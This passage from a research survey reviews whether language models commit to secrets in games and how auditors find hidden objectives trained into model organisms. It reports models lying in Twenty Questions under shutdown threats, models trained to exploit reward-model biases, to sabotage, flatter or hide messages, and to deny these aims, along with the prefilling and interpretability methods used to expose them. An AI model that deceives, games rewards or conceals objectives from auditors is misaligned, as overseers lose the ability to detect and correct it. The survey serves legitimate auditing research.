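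Language models can also write out possible future moves, which the game networks can't do, but the written moves may have little effect on the choice. In *Extracting Search Trees from LLM Reasoning Traces Reveals Myopic Planning*, Chen, Li and colleagues (2026) collected 9,696 pieces of written reasoning from 14 language models playing four-in-a-row. They turned each into a tree of the moves it considered, then compared two formulas for predicting the model's choice. The first used the whole tree, and the second used only the positions immediately after each candidate move. The second formula predicted better for every model they analysed. When only one formula was right, it was the second in 1,236 cases and the first in 512.

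Removing selected paragraphs from the reasoning also suggested that the models depended mostly on the immediate candidate moves. But the trees contained only the moves the models wrote down, and the full-tree formula can give misleading results when a tree omits the opponent's best reply. The study didn't examine activations, so it doesn't show whether the models look ahead internally.

Another advantage of games is that they have few possible actions. A Sokoban agent has four moves, so researchers can try every alternative direction at a square, and their probes need only five labels. A chess move has at most 64 possible destinations. A language model selects from many thousands of tokens and can express the same idea in many ways. If steering fails to produce a particular word, the model may still have produced the intended meaning, as when Haiku wrote "hare" after researchers injected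 a feature for "rabbit".

Some findings may still apply more widely. Sandmann and colleagues cite earlier work in which language models' middle layers contained a correct answer, but their late layers followed false examples in the prompt. They suggest similar conflicts could arise in any network that learns both a useful computation and a habit that is usually right.

Games also have a known reward. The Sokoban agent in the 2024 study lost 0.1 points for every step, gained 1 for putting a box on a goal square, lost 1 for removing it, and gained 10 for finishing the level. Taufeeque and colleagues could therefore compare the reward with what the agent had learned. Training had favoured short solutions, but the path channels did not seem to record the penalty for a route's steps. Short routes usually won because they connected a box to a goal square sooner, and the researchers used this to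 make the agent take the longer of two paths. Without a known reward, they could have described the agent's preference but not judged whether it matched what training had rewarded.

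## Games in which the model must keep a secret

In Hangman, one player keeps a word secret while the other guesses its letters, whereas chess and Sokoban hide nothing from an observer. A language model asked to host the game will usually reply that it has thought of a word and print a row of blanks. If it has chosen a word, that word is a target that should stay the same whatever letters the other player guesses. A target is called a commitment if the model fixes it before the observer's later questions, rather than making it up to fit answers already given. An outside program can check the host's answers by listing every word compatible with them. If the answers contradict each other, the list is empty.

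The suspicion that the model may have no secret goes back to Shanahan, McDonell and Reynolds (2023), in *Role-Play with Large Language Models*. They discussed Twenty Questions, in which one player thinks of an object and the other asks yes/no questions about it. They argued that a chatbot generates each answer to agree with the earlier ones, without picking an object at the start. Each answer narrows the set of objects it could still name. They proposed asking for the object at the end and then regenerating the reply. If the new reply names a different object that also fits the answers, the model had not chosen an object beforehand.

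### Where a choice could be stored

A person hosting Hangman remembers the word. A model hosting it in a standard chat works from the text of the whole conversation, which the software gives it again at every turn. *State over Tokens* (Levy, Elyoseph and colleagues, 2025) compares this to solving a problem on a whiteboard, one word at a time, while losing all memory every ten seconds except what is written on the board.

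*Sequential KV Cache Compression via Probabilistic Language Tries* (2026) gives a short proof that, with fixed weights, a model's activations at each position depend only on the text up to that point. This includes the activations that providers store in a KV cache between steps to avoid computing them again. Chance enters only when the software picks a token. If two games begin with exactly the same text, their activations are the same too, so the model can't use them to keep "planet" as its secret in one game and "rocket" in the other.

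A model could still compute "planet" from the opening in every game, and attention could make the word available at later turns, much as attention carries a rhyme through a line of verse. But the activations can't hold a choice that differs between games with identical text.

*Remembering a Number Without Revealing It* (Kocakir and Ugurdag, 2026) considers other places where a model could store the secret. The weights can't hold it, because they are the same for every user and don't change during a conversation. Writing it in the visible transcript reveals it, unless the model encodes it. Hidden reasoning is more promising, but many services discard it after each turn. Some newer OpenAI interfaces can keep it, and newer Claude models keep it by default, so a secret can survive there if the model writes it down. A separate memory outside the model would also work.

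*LLMs Can't Play Hangman* (Baldelli, Zouaq and colleagues, 2026) includes an example in which Gemini 3's secret word disappeared between turns. In the first turn, a summary of the model's reasoning gave the word as "GALAXY". When the user then asked whether the word contained an A, the new summary gave it as "JUNGLE", and Gemini answered no.

### Forking the dialogue

Baldelli and colleagues turned the regeneration test into a larger experiment. A program played Hangman against a model for four turns and then copied the conversation. In one copy, it asked the model to reveal the word. In each of five others, it asked whether the secret was one particular word, either the revealed word or one of four alternatives that also fitted the pattern of letters. The model passed only if it accepted the revealed word and rejected the alternatives. They ran the same test on a diagnosis game, in which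 the model plays a patient with a hidden illness.

The tests covered two of OpenAI's open GPT-OSS models and two Qwen3 models, with 50 games for each combination of model, game and memory design. The table shows the percentage of games passed, first for Hangman and then for diagnosis.

| Model | Conversation only | All reasoning kept | Model decides when to update a memory | Memory rewritten every turn |
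|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS 20B | 2, 2 | 94, 66 | 50, 46 | 76, 70 |
| GPT-OSS 120B | 12, 26 | 82, 54 | 72, 50 | 98, 96 |
| Qwen3 32B | 4, 12 | 94, 16 | 12, 14 | 92, 18 |
| Qwen3 235B | 12, 14 | 98, 82 | 78, 26 | 100, 56 |

A low pass rate needs a chance level, like any other score. If a model answered yes to each of the five questions independently with probability *q*, it would pass with probability

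q(1 − q)⁴

which is never more than about 8 per cent. Most of the results in the first column are therefore close to what unrelated answers could produce.

Keeping all the reasoning took about ten times as much text as keeping a short memory. The researchers also tried four existing memory systems, which store and retrieve information from a conversation. None passed more than 14 per cent of Hangman games, because the secret word had never been in the conversation. In the diagnosis game, though, one reached 50 per cent with GPT-OSS 120B.

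Baldelli and colleagues distinguished several kinds of failure: the model leaked the secret before the end, accepted the revealed word along with an alternative, accepted only an alternative, or rejected all five candidates. GPT-OSS 20B usually rejected everything, while GPT-OSS 120B often accepted several words in Hangman. Qwen3 32B tended to leak its diagnosis, which probably explains why a memory helped it so little in the diagnosis game. A model can therefore fail the test even when it has a secret.

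### Which secrets the impossibility theorem covers

Baldelli and colleagues also present a proof that a model can't play such games properly from the public conversation alone. Let *D* be the set of possible secrets, *H* the conversation so far, *x* the next question, and *R(s, H, x)* the correct answer if the secret is *s*. They define two conditions:

- **Hidden-state consistency.** For some fixed secret *s* in *D*, every reply equals *R(s, H, x)*.
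- **Public underdetermination.** Until the rules of the game single out one secret, at least one other secret still fits the conversation.

The theorem states that no agent whose replies depend only on *H* and *x* can guarantee both.

As worded, it has a counterexample. Suppose an agent uses "planet" whenever it receives the standard opening, and answers every guess correctly for that word. It needs no private memory because it can work out "planet" again from the opening at each turn. Yet it meets both conditions. All its answers agree with one fixed secret, and if the other player has guessed only the letter A, "plague" also fits, so the conversation has not given the word away.

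The proof establishes the narrower result that an agent that receives only the conversation can't host the game for every secret in *D*. It uses two secrets that fit the same conversation and a question that has a different answer for each. For "planet" and "plague", the question could be whether the word contains an N. The agent must respond with the same probabilities in both cases, so it can't be reliably correct for both words. The proof doesn't rule out an agent that always uses the same secret.

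The result therefore covers secrets that can differ while the public conversation stays the same, such as a word that someone draws at random and gives to the agent privately. It doesn't cover a secret that the opening and the weights determine, such as a word the model learned in training to keep secret. It doesn't apply to agents that have a private memory or keep their reasoning.

Some real models come close to the counterexample. Huang, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *On the Failure of Latent State Persistence in Large Language Models*, asked 17 models to think of a number from 1 to 10. They inserted a scripted reply confirming that the model had done so, then asked about each number in 200 separate runs. If a model always has exactly one number and answers truthfully, its probabilities of saying yes should satisfy

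P(yes to 1) + P(yes to 2) + … + P(yes to 10) = 1

even if the number changes from run to run. Seven of the models never said yes to any number. One version of GPT-4o had a total of 1.085, which looks almost right. But its total was 2.18 when the range was 1 to 3, and 0.08 when the range was 1 to 20, so the near match says little about commitment.

With much less randomness in the sampling, the same version said yes to 7 in 89.5 per cent of runs and to 6 in 8.5 per cent. Its total was 0.985. A model with a strong default can therefore come close to passing this test even if it has no record of a choice.

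Baldelli and colleagues found similar defaults. In Hangman, GPT-OSS 120B most often revealed "planet", and GPT-OSS 20B most often revealed "python". Even with these defaults, both models were inconsistent and failed most of the games when they had only the conversation. In the diagnosis games, GPT-OSS 120B most often revealed sarcoidosis, and this default may have helped it pass 26 per cent of them. Researchers can look for defaults by starting many games with the same opening and comparing the revealed secrets.

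### Apparent drift and apparent deception

A researcher who assumes that a model has a secret may mistake a changed answer for a change of mind. In *Probing the Lack of Stable Internal Beliefs in LLMs*, Luo, Xu and colleagues (2026) told models to choose secretly from ten options. After each turn, they copied the conversation and, in the copy, asked the model which option it had chosen. In the number game, GPT-4o's reported choice changed on 43 per cent of turns. The researchers interpreted such changes as drift in the model's internal belief.

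In *From Deceptive Outputs to Deceptive Mechanisms*, Shkolnikov (2026) argues that the model may have made no earlier choice to drift from. Asking about the choice adds text to the conversation, and the model may settle on an option only then. Shkolnikov gave Gemma 4 and Qwen 3.6 models ten options, told them to choose one secretly, and inserted the reply "DONE". Every run had the same text at that point, so no run could contain its own private choice. The models' later reports were spread across the ten options, and repeated questions produced drift like that in the earlier study.

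When the prompt stated that the secret choice was option 8, the models gave that option about 99.9 per cent of the probability, and the drift almost disappeared. The models could therefore keep track of a secret written in the text. These experiments don't rule out early representations of likely options. Researchers would need the models' activations to study those.

A model that never chose a secret can also appear to be lying. In *Lying to Win*, Marioriyad, Rohban and colleagues (2026) copied games of Twenty Questions and asked about a different object in each copy. They counted a game as deceptive if the model denied every object that still fitted its earlier answers, the same pattern that Baldelli and colleagues attribute to a missing secret. None of the three models did this under neutral instructions. When the prompt threatened to shut the model down if it lost, the rate rose to 26.72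 per cent for Gemini 2.5 Flash and 42 per cent for Qwen3 235B, but stayed at zero for GPT-4o.

Unlike in Hangman, the model had to write its selected object in a separate field at every turn, so a denial could contradict a written record. The threat clearly changed the models' answers. But the deception score uses only the yes/no answers, not the field. A model that wrote a new object in each copy to avoid saying yes would get the same score as one that denied the object it had just written. Comparing the field with the answer in each copy would distinguish these cases.

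### Counting the numbers that still fit

Kocakir and Ugurdag studied Bulls-and-Cows, where a program can count every possible secret exactly. The host picks a five-digit number with no repeated digits, and the first digit can't be zero. There are

9 × 9 × 8 × 7 × 6 = 27,216

such numbers. After each guess, the host says how many digits are correct and in the right place, and how many are correct but in the wrong place. If the secret is 12345, the guess 12385 scores +4 and the guess 45987 scores −2.

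The numbers that agree with all the answers so far form the consistent set. In simulations, an honest host drew a number at the start and scored every guess against it, and the guesser always chose a number from the consistent set. The median size of this set fell from 27,216 to 3,864 after one answer. By the fifth answer, only one number was left.

The researchers compared this host with one that ignores earlier answers and gives each score with the probability that a random secret would produce that score.

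| Answers given | Numbers still possible with an honest host (median) | Games in which the host that ignores earlier answers has contradicted itself |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 542 | 12% |
| 4 | 5 | 52% |
| 5 | 1 | 79% |

By the seventh answer, this host had contradicted itself in every game. Taking the earlier answers into account helps, but the host has to do so on almost every turn. A host that did so on 95 per cent of turns still contradicted itself in 12 per cent of games, because once no possible secret fits all the answers given, no later answer can fix the contradiction.

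### Five games with ChatGPT Voice

On 26 November 2026, Kocakir and Ugurdag played five games in Turkish against ChatGPT Voice. A program chose each guess from the numbers still consistent with ChatGPT's answers. In every game, ChatGPT said at the start that it had picked a number and later contradicted itself.

| Game | Numbers still possible after each answer | Number given at the end |
|---|---|---|
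| 1 | 3,864; 186; 3; 0 | 12450, which contradicts all 8 answers |
| 2 | 3,864; 186; 18; 2; 0 | 46780, which contradicts 5 of 6 |
| 3 | 7,020; 1,082; 220; 30; 0 | 63751, which contradicts 4 of 5 |
| 4 | 6,864; 810; 167; 20; 2; 1; 0 | 34785, which contradicts 5 of 7 |
| 5 | 1,272; 159; 20; 5; 2; 0 | None; ChatGPT said it had forgotten |

Until the first contradiction, the set of possible numbers shrank about as fast as it would with an honest host. In the fourth game, six answers left 73685 as the only possible number. The program guessed it, so the only consistent reply was +5, a win. ChatGPT replied +2, which left no possible number.

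Contradictions alone don't prove that ChatGPT had no number, because a host can have one and still score guesses wrongly. Huang and colleagues asked GPT-4o up to 250 questions comparing a secret object with others, for example by weight or length. Even when they told the model which object to use and gave it the correct rankings, it finished only 27.5 per cent of games without a contradiction. ChatGPT may have made scoring errors too, since it gave the same score five times in a row in the fifth game.

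A control game with the number written openly in the chat would show how often ChatGPT scores incorrectly. Without one, the best evidence that ChatGPT had no secret number is that each number it named contradicted most of its answers. Five games from one account can't give a precise failure rate.

### A host with no number

A host can avoid contradicting itself without committing to a secret number. At each turn, it picks a random number from those consistent with its earlier replies, answers as if that were the secret, and discards it. Kocakir and Ugurdag call this the superposition host, after Shanahan and colleagues' idea that all the objects still possible exist side by side.

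Its answers have exactly the same probabilities as those of an honest host. Let C₁ be the number of secrets left after one answer, C₂ the number left after two, and so on. For an honest host that picks its number at random, the probability of a given series of *t* answers to a given series of guesses is Cₜ/27,216, because exactly Cₜ of the starting numbers would produce those answers. The host with no number gives the first answer with probability C₁/27,216, the second with probability C₂/C₁, and so on. Multiplying these gives

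(C₁/27,216) × (C₂/C₁) × … × (Cₜ/Cₜ₋₁) = Cₜ/27,216

In the first ChatGPT game, for example, two answers left 186 of the 27,216 possible numbers. Either host would give those answers with probability 186/27,216, or about 0.7 per cent.

In 300 simulated games with each host, the guesser needed an average of 5.92 guesses whether or not the host had a number. More games wouldn't help an ordinary player tell the hosts apart, because the player sees only one version of each game, and the answers, the length of the game and the number revealed at the end follow the same distribution for both hosts. An observer who can copy the conversation could tell them apart, since copies of the host with no number would often reveal different numbers.

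A host with no number can also use this freedom to prolong the game. When the simulated host always gave the answer that left the most candidate numbers, the game lasted 8.37 guesses on average, 41 per cent longer, without the host ever contradicting itself.

Kocakir and Ugurdag propose using a hash, a fixed-length fingerprint that a program computes from data, to show that the host fixed the secret number before the game began. Before the first guess, a program outside the model draws the number, joins it to a long random string called a salt, and publishes the hash of the two. At the end, the program reveals the number and the salt, and the player recomputes the hash and compares it with the published one. Finding a different number and salt with the same hash is practically impossible, so a match shows that the number didn't change. Without the salt, the player could hash all 27,216 possible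 numbers and find the secret immediately.

The player has to compare the whole hash, because eight characters have only about 4.3 billion possible values, few enough for a dishonest host to search for another number whose hash starts with the same eight. For voice games, the researchers suggest reading out the first few characters and showing the rest in the app.

In this design, the program also scores the guesses, and the model only passes on the results. The hash therefore proves that the program committed to a number, but gives no evidence that the model represents one. A game without contradictions shows only that the model's answers are consistent with some target. Commitment also requires that the model fixed one particular target before the questions began. To test for it, a researcher needs a record from before the first question, such as a word in the model's kept reasoning or a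 prediction from a frozen probe, and must check that later answers follow that record when other secrets would fit equally well.

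## Models trained to have a known hidden objective

A chatbot hosting Hangman usually has no secret word for an observer to find. Researchers can solve this problem by training a secret into a model's weights. Because they chose the secret, they can score any attempt to discover it. A model organism is a model deliberately trained to have a known unwanted trait so that researchers can test detection methods on it. The simplest ones hide a single word. Others have a hidden objective, an aim or tendency that guides the model's behaviour across many situations and that it does not disclose when asked.

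### A secret word in the weights

In *Towards eliciting latent knowledge from LLMs with mechanistic interpretability*, Cywiński, Ryd and colleagues (2025) trained 20 versions of Gemma 2 9B to play Taboo, a game in which one player describes a word without saying it. Each version had its own secret word, such as "smile". The training conversations contained hints, wrong guesses and requests for more hints, but never the word itself. Each version therefore had to infer its word from the hints, and it learned not to confirm the word even when a player guessed it.

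While the "smile" model gave hints, the logit lens showed a high probability for "smile" around layers 30 to 37, although the model never wrote the word. To turn this into a test, the researchers averaged each token's probability at layer 32 over the whole response, removed the tokens the model had written, and took the most probable remaining tokens as guesses. They also tried a sparse autoencoder at the same layer and matched its most active features to words.

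The table shows how often each method found the secret word in at least one of ten responses.

| Method | Guesses per response | Secret words found |
|---|---|---|
| Ask for the word | 1 | 0% |
| Begin the model's reply with "My secret word is", before any play | 1 | 15% |
| The same, after three turns of play | 1 | 70% |
| Give the hints to another model | 1 | 95% |
| Logit lens | 1 | 35% |
| Logit lens | 5 | 75% |
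| Sparse autoencoder | 1 | 35% |
| Sparse autoencoder | 5 | 55% |

In the most successful method, another model, Gemma 3 12B, read the hints and guessed the word without using activations. The logit lens reached 75 per cent only with five guesses for each of ten responses, up to 50 in all. Cywiński and colleagues expect guessing from hints to fail on a model that actively conceals an objective. That is plausible, but Taboo can't show whether reading activations adds anything, because a good hint already reveals the word.

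The follow-up, *Eliciting Secret Knowledge from Language Models* (Cywiński, Ryd and colleagues, 2025), added two secrets that are harder to guess from ordinary replies. Each model in one set answered every question as if the user were one particular gender, male or female, but denied knowing the user's gender. Another model followed instructions written in Base64, a simple encoding, and refused to reveal them. A smaller language model acted as the auditor and guessed the secret with or without each tool's results.

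In ordinary conversations, the logit lens and the sparse autoencoder helped the auditor in most settings. The same tools gave almost no benefit when applied to the original models, before the secret training, so the useful information came from that training. When the auditor asked for the secret directly, prefilling worked better. In prefilling, the investigator writes the first words of the model's reply, such as "My secret is:", and the model continues from there. Prefilling, and a variant in which the model writes the user's next message, succeeded more than 90 per cent of the time for the gender and Base64 secrets. White-box tools, which read or change activations, did less well than these black-box tools, which need only inputs and outputs. This is partly because a model can refuse a direct question without using its secret, so its activations may not represent the secret at all.

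If a tester writes the start of a confession and has a model continue it, a model with nothing to hide may confess too, so the test needs a control. Kane, Jiao and colleagues (2026), in *Uncovering Hidden Behaviours in Language Models via Limited-Parameter Finetuning*, trained five models to misbehave only when their instructions implied that nobody would review the output. One, for example, stopped warning users about obvious dangers. They also trained five well-behaved controls. When they tried five prefilling attacks and five that made the model write as something other than the assistant, the controls described the bad behaviour as their own about as often as the misbehaving models did.

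### An objective learned from documents

In *Auditing language models for hidden objectives*, Marks, Treutlein and colleagues (2025) trained an objective into a model, rather than a fact. Developers often train chatbots with a reward model, which learns to predict how people would rate a response and then scores the chatbot's answers during training. If the reward model has systematic errors, the chatbot can learn to exploit them by producing responses that score well but that people don't want. Marks and colleagues deliberately gave their model the objective of exploiting such errors.

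*Open source replication of the auditing game model organism* repeats the procedure on Llama 3.3 70B. Anthropic explains that in the first of three stages, the model trains on synthetic documents describing 52 supposed biases of reward models. In one such fictional background story, an Oxford study covers more than 500 reward models, and people then share AI-written recipes that inappropriately include chocolate. The second stage trains the model to exploit some of the biases, and the third trains it not to reveal its objective when questioned.

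Marks and colleagues left a few biases out of the second stage of training, so the model had only read about them, but it exploited these too. This is good evidence that the model had a general aim of getting high scores from reward models, because a learned list of habits would not have included these biases.

Four teams then investigated the model without knowing its objective, and three found it. Those three had the model's weights and training data, while the fourth could only send it prompts and read the replies. The successful teams used sparse autoencoders, unusual prompts and searches of the training data. Greater access probably helped, but with only one team in the restricted group, we can't separate the effect of access from the skill of the team. We also can't tell how much the weights would have helped without the data, because searching the documents about reward-model biases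 is a very direct route to the answer.

People can't repeat an auditing game once they know the answer. Anthropic's *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents* describes language models that replace the human teams, and reports that one of them found seven of ten implanted behaviours.

### Fifty-six models and one investigator

In *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) used an automated investigator to compare tools on a much larger set of models. They trained each model, a version of Llama 3.3 70B, to act as a fictional chatbot called PRISM-4 with one of 14 hidden behaviours. Some of these behaviours appear in most conversations, such as flattering the user or promoting itself. Others appear only in particular contexts, such as favouring Russia's interests in policy discussions or giving only positive feedback to people who work at Anthropic.

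The researchers implanted each behaviour in two ways:

- **Demonstrations.** The model trained on 3,000 conversations that showed the behaviour and 3,000 ordinary ones.
- **Documents.** The model trained on 40,000 synthetic documents reporting that evaluators had observed the behaviour in PRISM-4.

Many of the resulting models confessed when asked, so the researchers trained them further not to. They collected prompts that had led to confessions and rewrote the answers without the admissions. In supervised fine-tuning (SFT), the model learned to imitate the rewritten answers. In Kahneman-Tversky optimisation (KTO), it also learned to avoid the original confessions, which reduced confessions further. Combining 14 behaviours, two ways of implanting them and two ways of discouraging confession produced 56 models.

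The investigator was an agent based on Claude Haiku 4.5. It could always chat with the model and write the model's system prompt, the instructions that come before a conversation. In most tests, it also had one other tool. After writing 25,000 tokens, the agent made ten predictions about the hidden behaviour, and another language model judged whether any of them was right. The agent investigated every model 16 times with each tool, so each percentage in the next table comes from 896 investigations.

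| Tool added to ordinary chat | Success rate |
|---|---|
| None | 35.5% |
| Text completion, with many generated prompts | 58.0% |
| Writing the user's messages, with many generated prompts | 53.2% |
| Prefilling, with many generated prompts | 51.6% |
| The same three tools, with prompts written by the agent | 34.5–35.0% |
| Transcripts from Petri, an automated auditor | 30.9% |
| Steering towards honesty | 22.3% |

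In text completion, the model continues raw text that isn't laid out as a conversation. The three best tools used a second language model to write up to 100 varied prompts and returned all the results together. Without this help, the same techniques were no better than chatting.

Under each score, an agent can make nine wrong predictions for every right one and still succeed. A success therefore means that the correct answer was on a short list, not that the agent had identified the behaviour with confidence. Such a list would still be useful to an auditor who could test each item.

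### Success depended on the training

Text completion with generated prompts found 86.6 per cent of behaviours in the document-trained models with SFT, and 82.6 per cent in those with KTO. Since each of the four groups contains 14 models, the overall rate of 58.0 per cent implies an average of only about 31 per cent on the models trained on demonstrations. This is the best tool in the table, but its lead comes almost entirely from the document-trained models. The tool also resembles their training, because a model trained on documents about PRISM-4 may reproduce similar text when asked to continue a document.

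The five white-box tools were the logit lens, sparse autoencoders, activation oracles and two kinds of steering. Activation oracles are language models trained to describe another model's activations in words. The tools raised the average success rate on document-trained models with SFT from 40.2 to 46.9 per cent. They made little difference on demonstration-trained models with SFT, and they lowered success on KTO models by 3.5 to 3.8 percentage points. The researchers had adjusted the tools using 12 of the SFT models, which may explain part of this pattern.

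The models trained on demonstrations and with KTO were the hardest to audit, with an average success rate of 22.2 per cent. On these models, nine of the 12 tools did worse than plain chat, and none beat it by more than 2.1 points.

White-box tools did make a large difference in some cases. One document-trained model was sceptical of AI regulation when discussing specific laws. With chat alone, the agent discovered this in one of 16 attempts. It succeeded in eight with sparse autoencoders, whose active features concerned AI governance and criticism of government, and in 14 with activation oracles. But it succeeded in 15 with each of two black-box tools.

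### Good evidence that the agent didn't use

Sheshadri and colleagues also scored the tools without an investigator agent. In one test, they gave a tool's entire output to Claude Haiku 4.5 and asked for ten predictions. In another, a model that was given the correct answer judged whether individual outputs were strong evidence for it. Some tools did well on these tests but didn't help the agent, which the researchers call the tool-to-agent gap.

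The agent didn't try text completion in two-thirds of the investigations where it was available. When it could prefill the model's responses, it often supplied words that the model would probably have written anyway.

Other tools drew the agent away from better methods. After reading the Petri summaries, it questioned the model about a third as often as without them. In 41 of 64 attempts, it discovered that a model deferred to mistaken users, compared with 17 without Petri, but it discovered a concern for animal welfare in only 37 attempts, down from 60. Steering towards honesty was worse still, because the steered models often admitted to faults they did not have, and the agent followed these false leads.

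The agent could also have the right evidence and draw the wrong conclusion. One model passed impossible programming tasks by storing the answers to the tests, the reward hacking described earlier. Its sparse autoencoder features referred to the input and output formats of competitive programming problems, but the agent asked general questions about puzzles and code instead of setting an impossible task. Another model became steadily more enthusiastic during a conversation. The Petri summaries described this directly, but the agent mistook it for flattery.

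A tool's success rate therefore partly measures how well Claude Haiku 4.5 uses it. A more capable investigator might get more from white-box tools, and Sheshadri and colleagues suggest that the advantage of generated prompts may shrink as agents improve.

### Do the models have the traits they are meant to have?

If training fails to implant a behaviour, an investigator who correctly finds nothing scores zero. Sheshadri and colleagues checked whether training had worked by running 50 scenarios designed to bring out each behaviour. They report that all 56 models showed their behaviour more strongly than the original Llama did. This is a weak test, since even a small increase would be enough to pass.

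Kane and colleagues set a higher screening threshold for a smaller set of AuditBench models, built on Qwen3-14B with demonstrations and KTO. They wrote prompts that should trigger each behaviour. In one, a user who works at Anthropic asks for feedback on a badly designed safety test. A model passed if it showed its behaviour on more than half of the trigger prompts and did so clearly more often than the original Qwen3-14B, with the lower end of the 95 per cent confidence interval for the difference above 20 percentage points.

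Only seven of the 13 models they screened met both conditions. The six failures were the models that were supposed to:

- flatter users
- defer to users' mistakes
- promote themselves
- favour Russia
- hide messages about AI welfare in synthetic data
- write reward functions that an AI could exploit

If six of the 13 models really lacked their behaviours, even a perfect investigator would score only 54 per cent. But this limit doesn't apply directly to the AuditBench success rates, which come from Llama models about five times as large. The AuditBench agent reliably found flattery and self-promotion in the Llama models through chat alone, although the Qwen models trained to show those behaviours failed the screening.

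Some of the failures may also come from the scoring rule. AuditBench describes its flattery model as flattering users in a sensible and appropriate way. Kane and colleagues' judge looked for unwarranted praise of weak work with no real criticism, so a model that praised the work fairly and then criticised it would have failed. AuditBench also describes the preference for Russia as subtle, but the judge gave no credit to a balanced answer with a neutral conclusion. The screening is good evidence that several of the Qwen models don't show their documented behaviour clearly, but it can't show whether the behaviour is absent, too subtle for the judge, or different from what the judge was looking for.

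Kane and colleagues needed clear cases to test a new detection method. They trained a small share of a model's adjustable weights on examples of a suspected behaviour and measured how quickly the model learned it. All seven models that qualified as clear cases learned related behaviours faster than the original Qwen3-14B. As in the studies that examined only successful couplets, this result may not extend to the cases the researchers left out.

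Training can also add traits that nobody intended. In the first version of AuditBench, many KTO models finished an answer and then wrote the user's next message, because an average of 11.2 per cent of the training pairs had, by mistake, a user's message in place of the assistant's answer. Sheshadri and colleagues corrected the data, retrained the models and repeated the experiments. In the worst model, the fault fell from 66.3 per cent of test responses to 0.6 per cent, and the remaining cases were false alarms. The original Llama also had habits that the researchers did not remove. If an agent reports one of these, the score counts it as a failure even though the habit is real.

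### Traces left by training

A model organism can also be too easy to investigate. Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025), in *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences*, examined 33 model organisms, including Taboo models. They ran each model and its original version on 10,000 ordinary web texts and calculated

d = mean of (h after training − h before training)

where *h* is the activation at a middle layer, separately for each of the first five tokens. The texts had nothing to do with the secret training, so *d* might have been expected to contain little about it. But when they added *d* to the activations of a model that had learned to love cats, and asked for a joke about a barista and a physicist, it wrote about "a cozy cat coffee".

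They then gave these results to an investigator based on GPT-5. With the traces and five questions to the model, the investigator identified the general subject of the training for 91 per cent of the model organisms. Without the traces, it did so for 39 per cent, even with 50 questions. For more detailed descriptions, the figures were 30 per cent with the traces and 1 per cent without them.

Minder and colleagues attribute the traces to overfitting. When every training example concerns cake, the model can reduce its errors by representing cake all the time. Ordinary chat training, which covers many subjects, left little or no readable trace. A tool that works on a narrowly trained model may therefore be detecting the subject of the model's training data, and it could fail on an objective that arose from varied training.

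Mixing unrelated text into the training data largely removes the traces. In tests on three small models with implanted false facts, the investigator's average grade never rose above 2 out of 5 when half of that data was ordinary web text. But one of the models also learned the false facts less well.

For an earlier draft of their follow-up, Cywiński and colleagues trained the Taboo models without unrelated conversations. They later judged that this had made white-box tools "unrealistically effective", so they retrained the models with ten times as much unrelated data as secret data. When an auditor asked the new Taboo models for their word directly, almost every method failed. The original 20 Taboo models had the same narrow training as those in the earlier draft, so their logit lens scores are probably too high as well.

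The traces may also help explain why document-trained models were the easiest to audit in AuditBench. Sheshadri and colleagues mixed the demonstrations with an equal number of ordinary conversations, but they don't mention doing the same with the documents. Another possible reason is that these models had read descriptions of their own behaviour and could repeat them.

Training on synthetic documents doesn't always leave obvious traces in a model, however. In *Believe It or Not*, Slocum, Minder and colleagues (2025) used such documents to implant false facts, such as the claim that cakes bake best at 450°F. The models often applied these facts in related tasks and defended them when challenged, much as they would with facts learned in ordinary training. To keep a model from bringing up the false fact in unrelated conversations, the researchers had to add a marker to each document and mix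 in an equal amount of web text.

Even with these precautions, linear probes could distinguish most of the implanted falsehoods from true statements, failing only on the most plausible ones, such as invented news from after the model's original training. The probes may have relied partly on the style of the documents, which contained more expressions of surprise than ordinary web text. A similar quirk could let an investigator detect an implanted objective that would be much harder to find if it had arisen naturally.

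### The case for known answers

If an auditor examines an ordinary model and finds no hidden objective, either there is none or the method missed it. Nobody can tell which without testing the method on models where the answer is known. Model organisms, which are trained to have a known hidden objective, let researchers count the misses, and harmless comparison models let them count the false alarms.

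*Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur* (Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues, 2026) tests the audit that Anthropic uses before releasing a model. A person working with an automated agent identified three models trained to sabotage the company and did not flag two harmless ones. The saboteurs were not trained to conceal their aims, so catching them is a minimum requirement for an audit, and the result is weak evidence about whether an audit would catch models that hide their aims.

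Minder and colleagues, who documented the traces, still favour using model organisms to test detection methods, but recommend mixing in as much unrelated data as possible without losing the implanted trait. Sheshadri and colleagues recommend testing each tool on models with several kinds of training, because nobody knows which kind future models with concealed aims will resemble most. A tool's failure on an easy model organism is more informative than its success, because a tool that can't find a narrowly trained behaviour is unlikely to find one that varied training has spread more widely through the network.

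Researchers can sometimes avoid implanting a behaviour by using one that others have already found. An earlier large-scale search found prompts that make Qwen3.6-35B-A3B claim to have run code when it hasn't, but none that make it lash out at users or recommend hard drugs. When Kane and colleagues trained 5 per cent of the adjustable weights on examples of false claims about running code, the model showed the behaviour 64 per cent as strongly as after full training. The figure was zero for the other two behaviours. These results agree with the search, but the search could have missed prompts that trigger the other two behaviours, so it is less certain that the model lacks them than that it has the first.

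## From planned words to concealed objectives

Developers also need to find objectives that nobody implanted on purpose. Methods that reveal a planned rhyme might help, because a concealed objective may also affect a model's activations without appearing in its output. But a rhyme comes at a known place, belongs to a small set of words and is quick to check, and none of this is true of an objective.

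### What makes an objective harder to find

A concealed objective has no known point of intervention like the line break, because it may affect situations that have little in common. The fictional study behind the reward-model experiment in the previous section lists biases as different as adding chocolate to recipes and avoiding telling people to see a doctor. An investigator who didn't know about the study would have no reason to examine recipes and medical advice together, or to expect the same aim behind both.

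Each couplet in Ma and Rui's data ended in a word that could serve as a label for training a probe. Nobody has a similar list of possible objectives, and some objectives don't correspond to a single word. A probe for "chocolate" might detect the habit of adding chocolate to recipes but miss the aim of scoring well with reward models. Knowing that aim would let a developer predict the other habits.

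An outside check is also less conclusive. A chocolate recipe is compatible with many aims, including an honest attempt to please someone with a sweet tooth. As with reward hacking, a tester can tell the aims apart only in situations where they lead to different outputs, and it's hard to design such situations without already suspecting a particular aim.

Every couplet calls for a rhyme, but an objective may affect very few conversations. If it shows in one conversation in 1,000, the chance of missing it in 1,000 independent tests is

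0.999¹⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 0.37

A developer would need about 3,000 conversations for a 95 per cent chance of encountering it once, and would then still have to recognise it.

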